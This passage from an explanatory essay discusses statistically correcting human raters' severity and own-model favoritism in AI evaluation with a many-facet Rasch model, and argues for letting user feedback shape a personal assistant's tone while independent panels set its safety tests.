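If the ratings already exist, a developer can try to estimate each rater's habits and subtract them. Exam boards have long done this for essay markers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one such method, the many-facet Rasch model, to OpenAI's summary ratings. Its formula gives the odds that a rater chooses one score rather than the score just below it:

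log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here, Pₖ is the probability of giving score k, θ is the quality of the summary, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is that rater's reluctance to use score k. If one rater's ρ is 1 higher than another's, her odds of giving a 6 rather than a 5 are about 2.7 times lower.

The data contained 6,312 ratings by 15 people of summaries from 19 sources, including human writers. T5, which had learned from example summaries rather than from human feedback, had the highest raw average of any model. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above every other model and the human-written summaries. The raters for one of the two happened to include a severe one who rarely strayed from the middle of the scale.

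This shows that the choice of raters can change a ranking, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish had no independent measure of quality, and they fitted the formula separately for each source, which makes the corrected scores harder to compare. They describe the work as a proof of concept.

The standard formula would not remove an own-model effect either, because it gives each rater the same severity towards every summary from a source, whoever trained the model. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) makes the general point that constant severity may be unrealistic when raters treat some subjects differently. A developer could add a term that applies only when a rater trained the model, as in the example with A and B.

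That works only if trainers also rate other people's models. If A had rated only A's model and B only B's, the developer would have an 8 and a 6.9 but couldn't tell whether the gap came from quality, leniency or favoritism. The extra term would also remove any credit a model deserved for suiting its trainer. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* says that no analysis can reliably correct bias caused by a lack of blinding. Correction is therefore best kept for ratings that a developer can't collect again.

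### Taste and safety in a personal assistant

The woman with the customized assistant does not need most of these remedies to decide whether she likes it. If she enjoys its jokes partly because she taught it to make them, she still enjoys them, and a developer who corrected her ratings to match a blind panel's would give her a worse assistant.

A user's fondness for the assistant should not affect whether it gives the right dose of a medicine or helps her poison a neighbor. A wrong dose is just as dangerous to a user who loves the assistant, and the neighbor never agreed to the risk. Other facts about the user can still matter. For example, the assistant should take her nut allergy into account when it suggests a recipe because the allergy is real, whatever rating she gives the recipe.

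A developer could let her feedback change the assistant's tone, length and humor, while people who have no stake in the assistant set the safety tests. She would need to repeat those tests after the assistant had adapted to her, because in Ibrahim's experiments, training a model to be warmer also made it less accurate.

Some requests involve both taste and safety. If she asks for fewer warnings, she may just be tired of reading the same sentence about consulting a doctor. The assistant can shorten its warnings or stop repeating them, but it should still tell her when two of her medicines are dangerous together.
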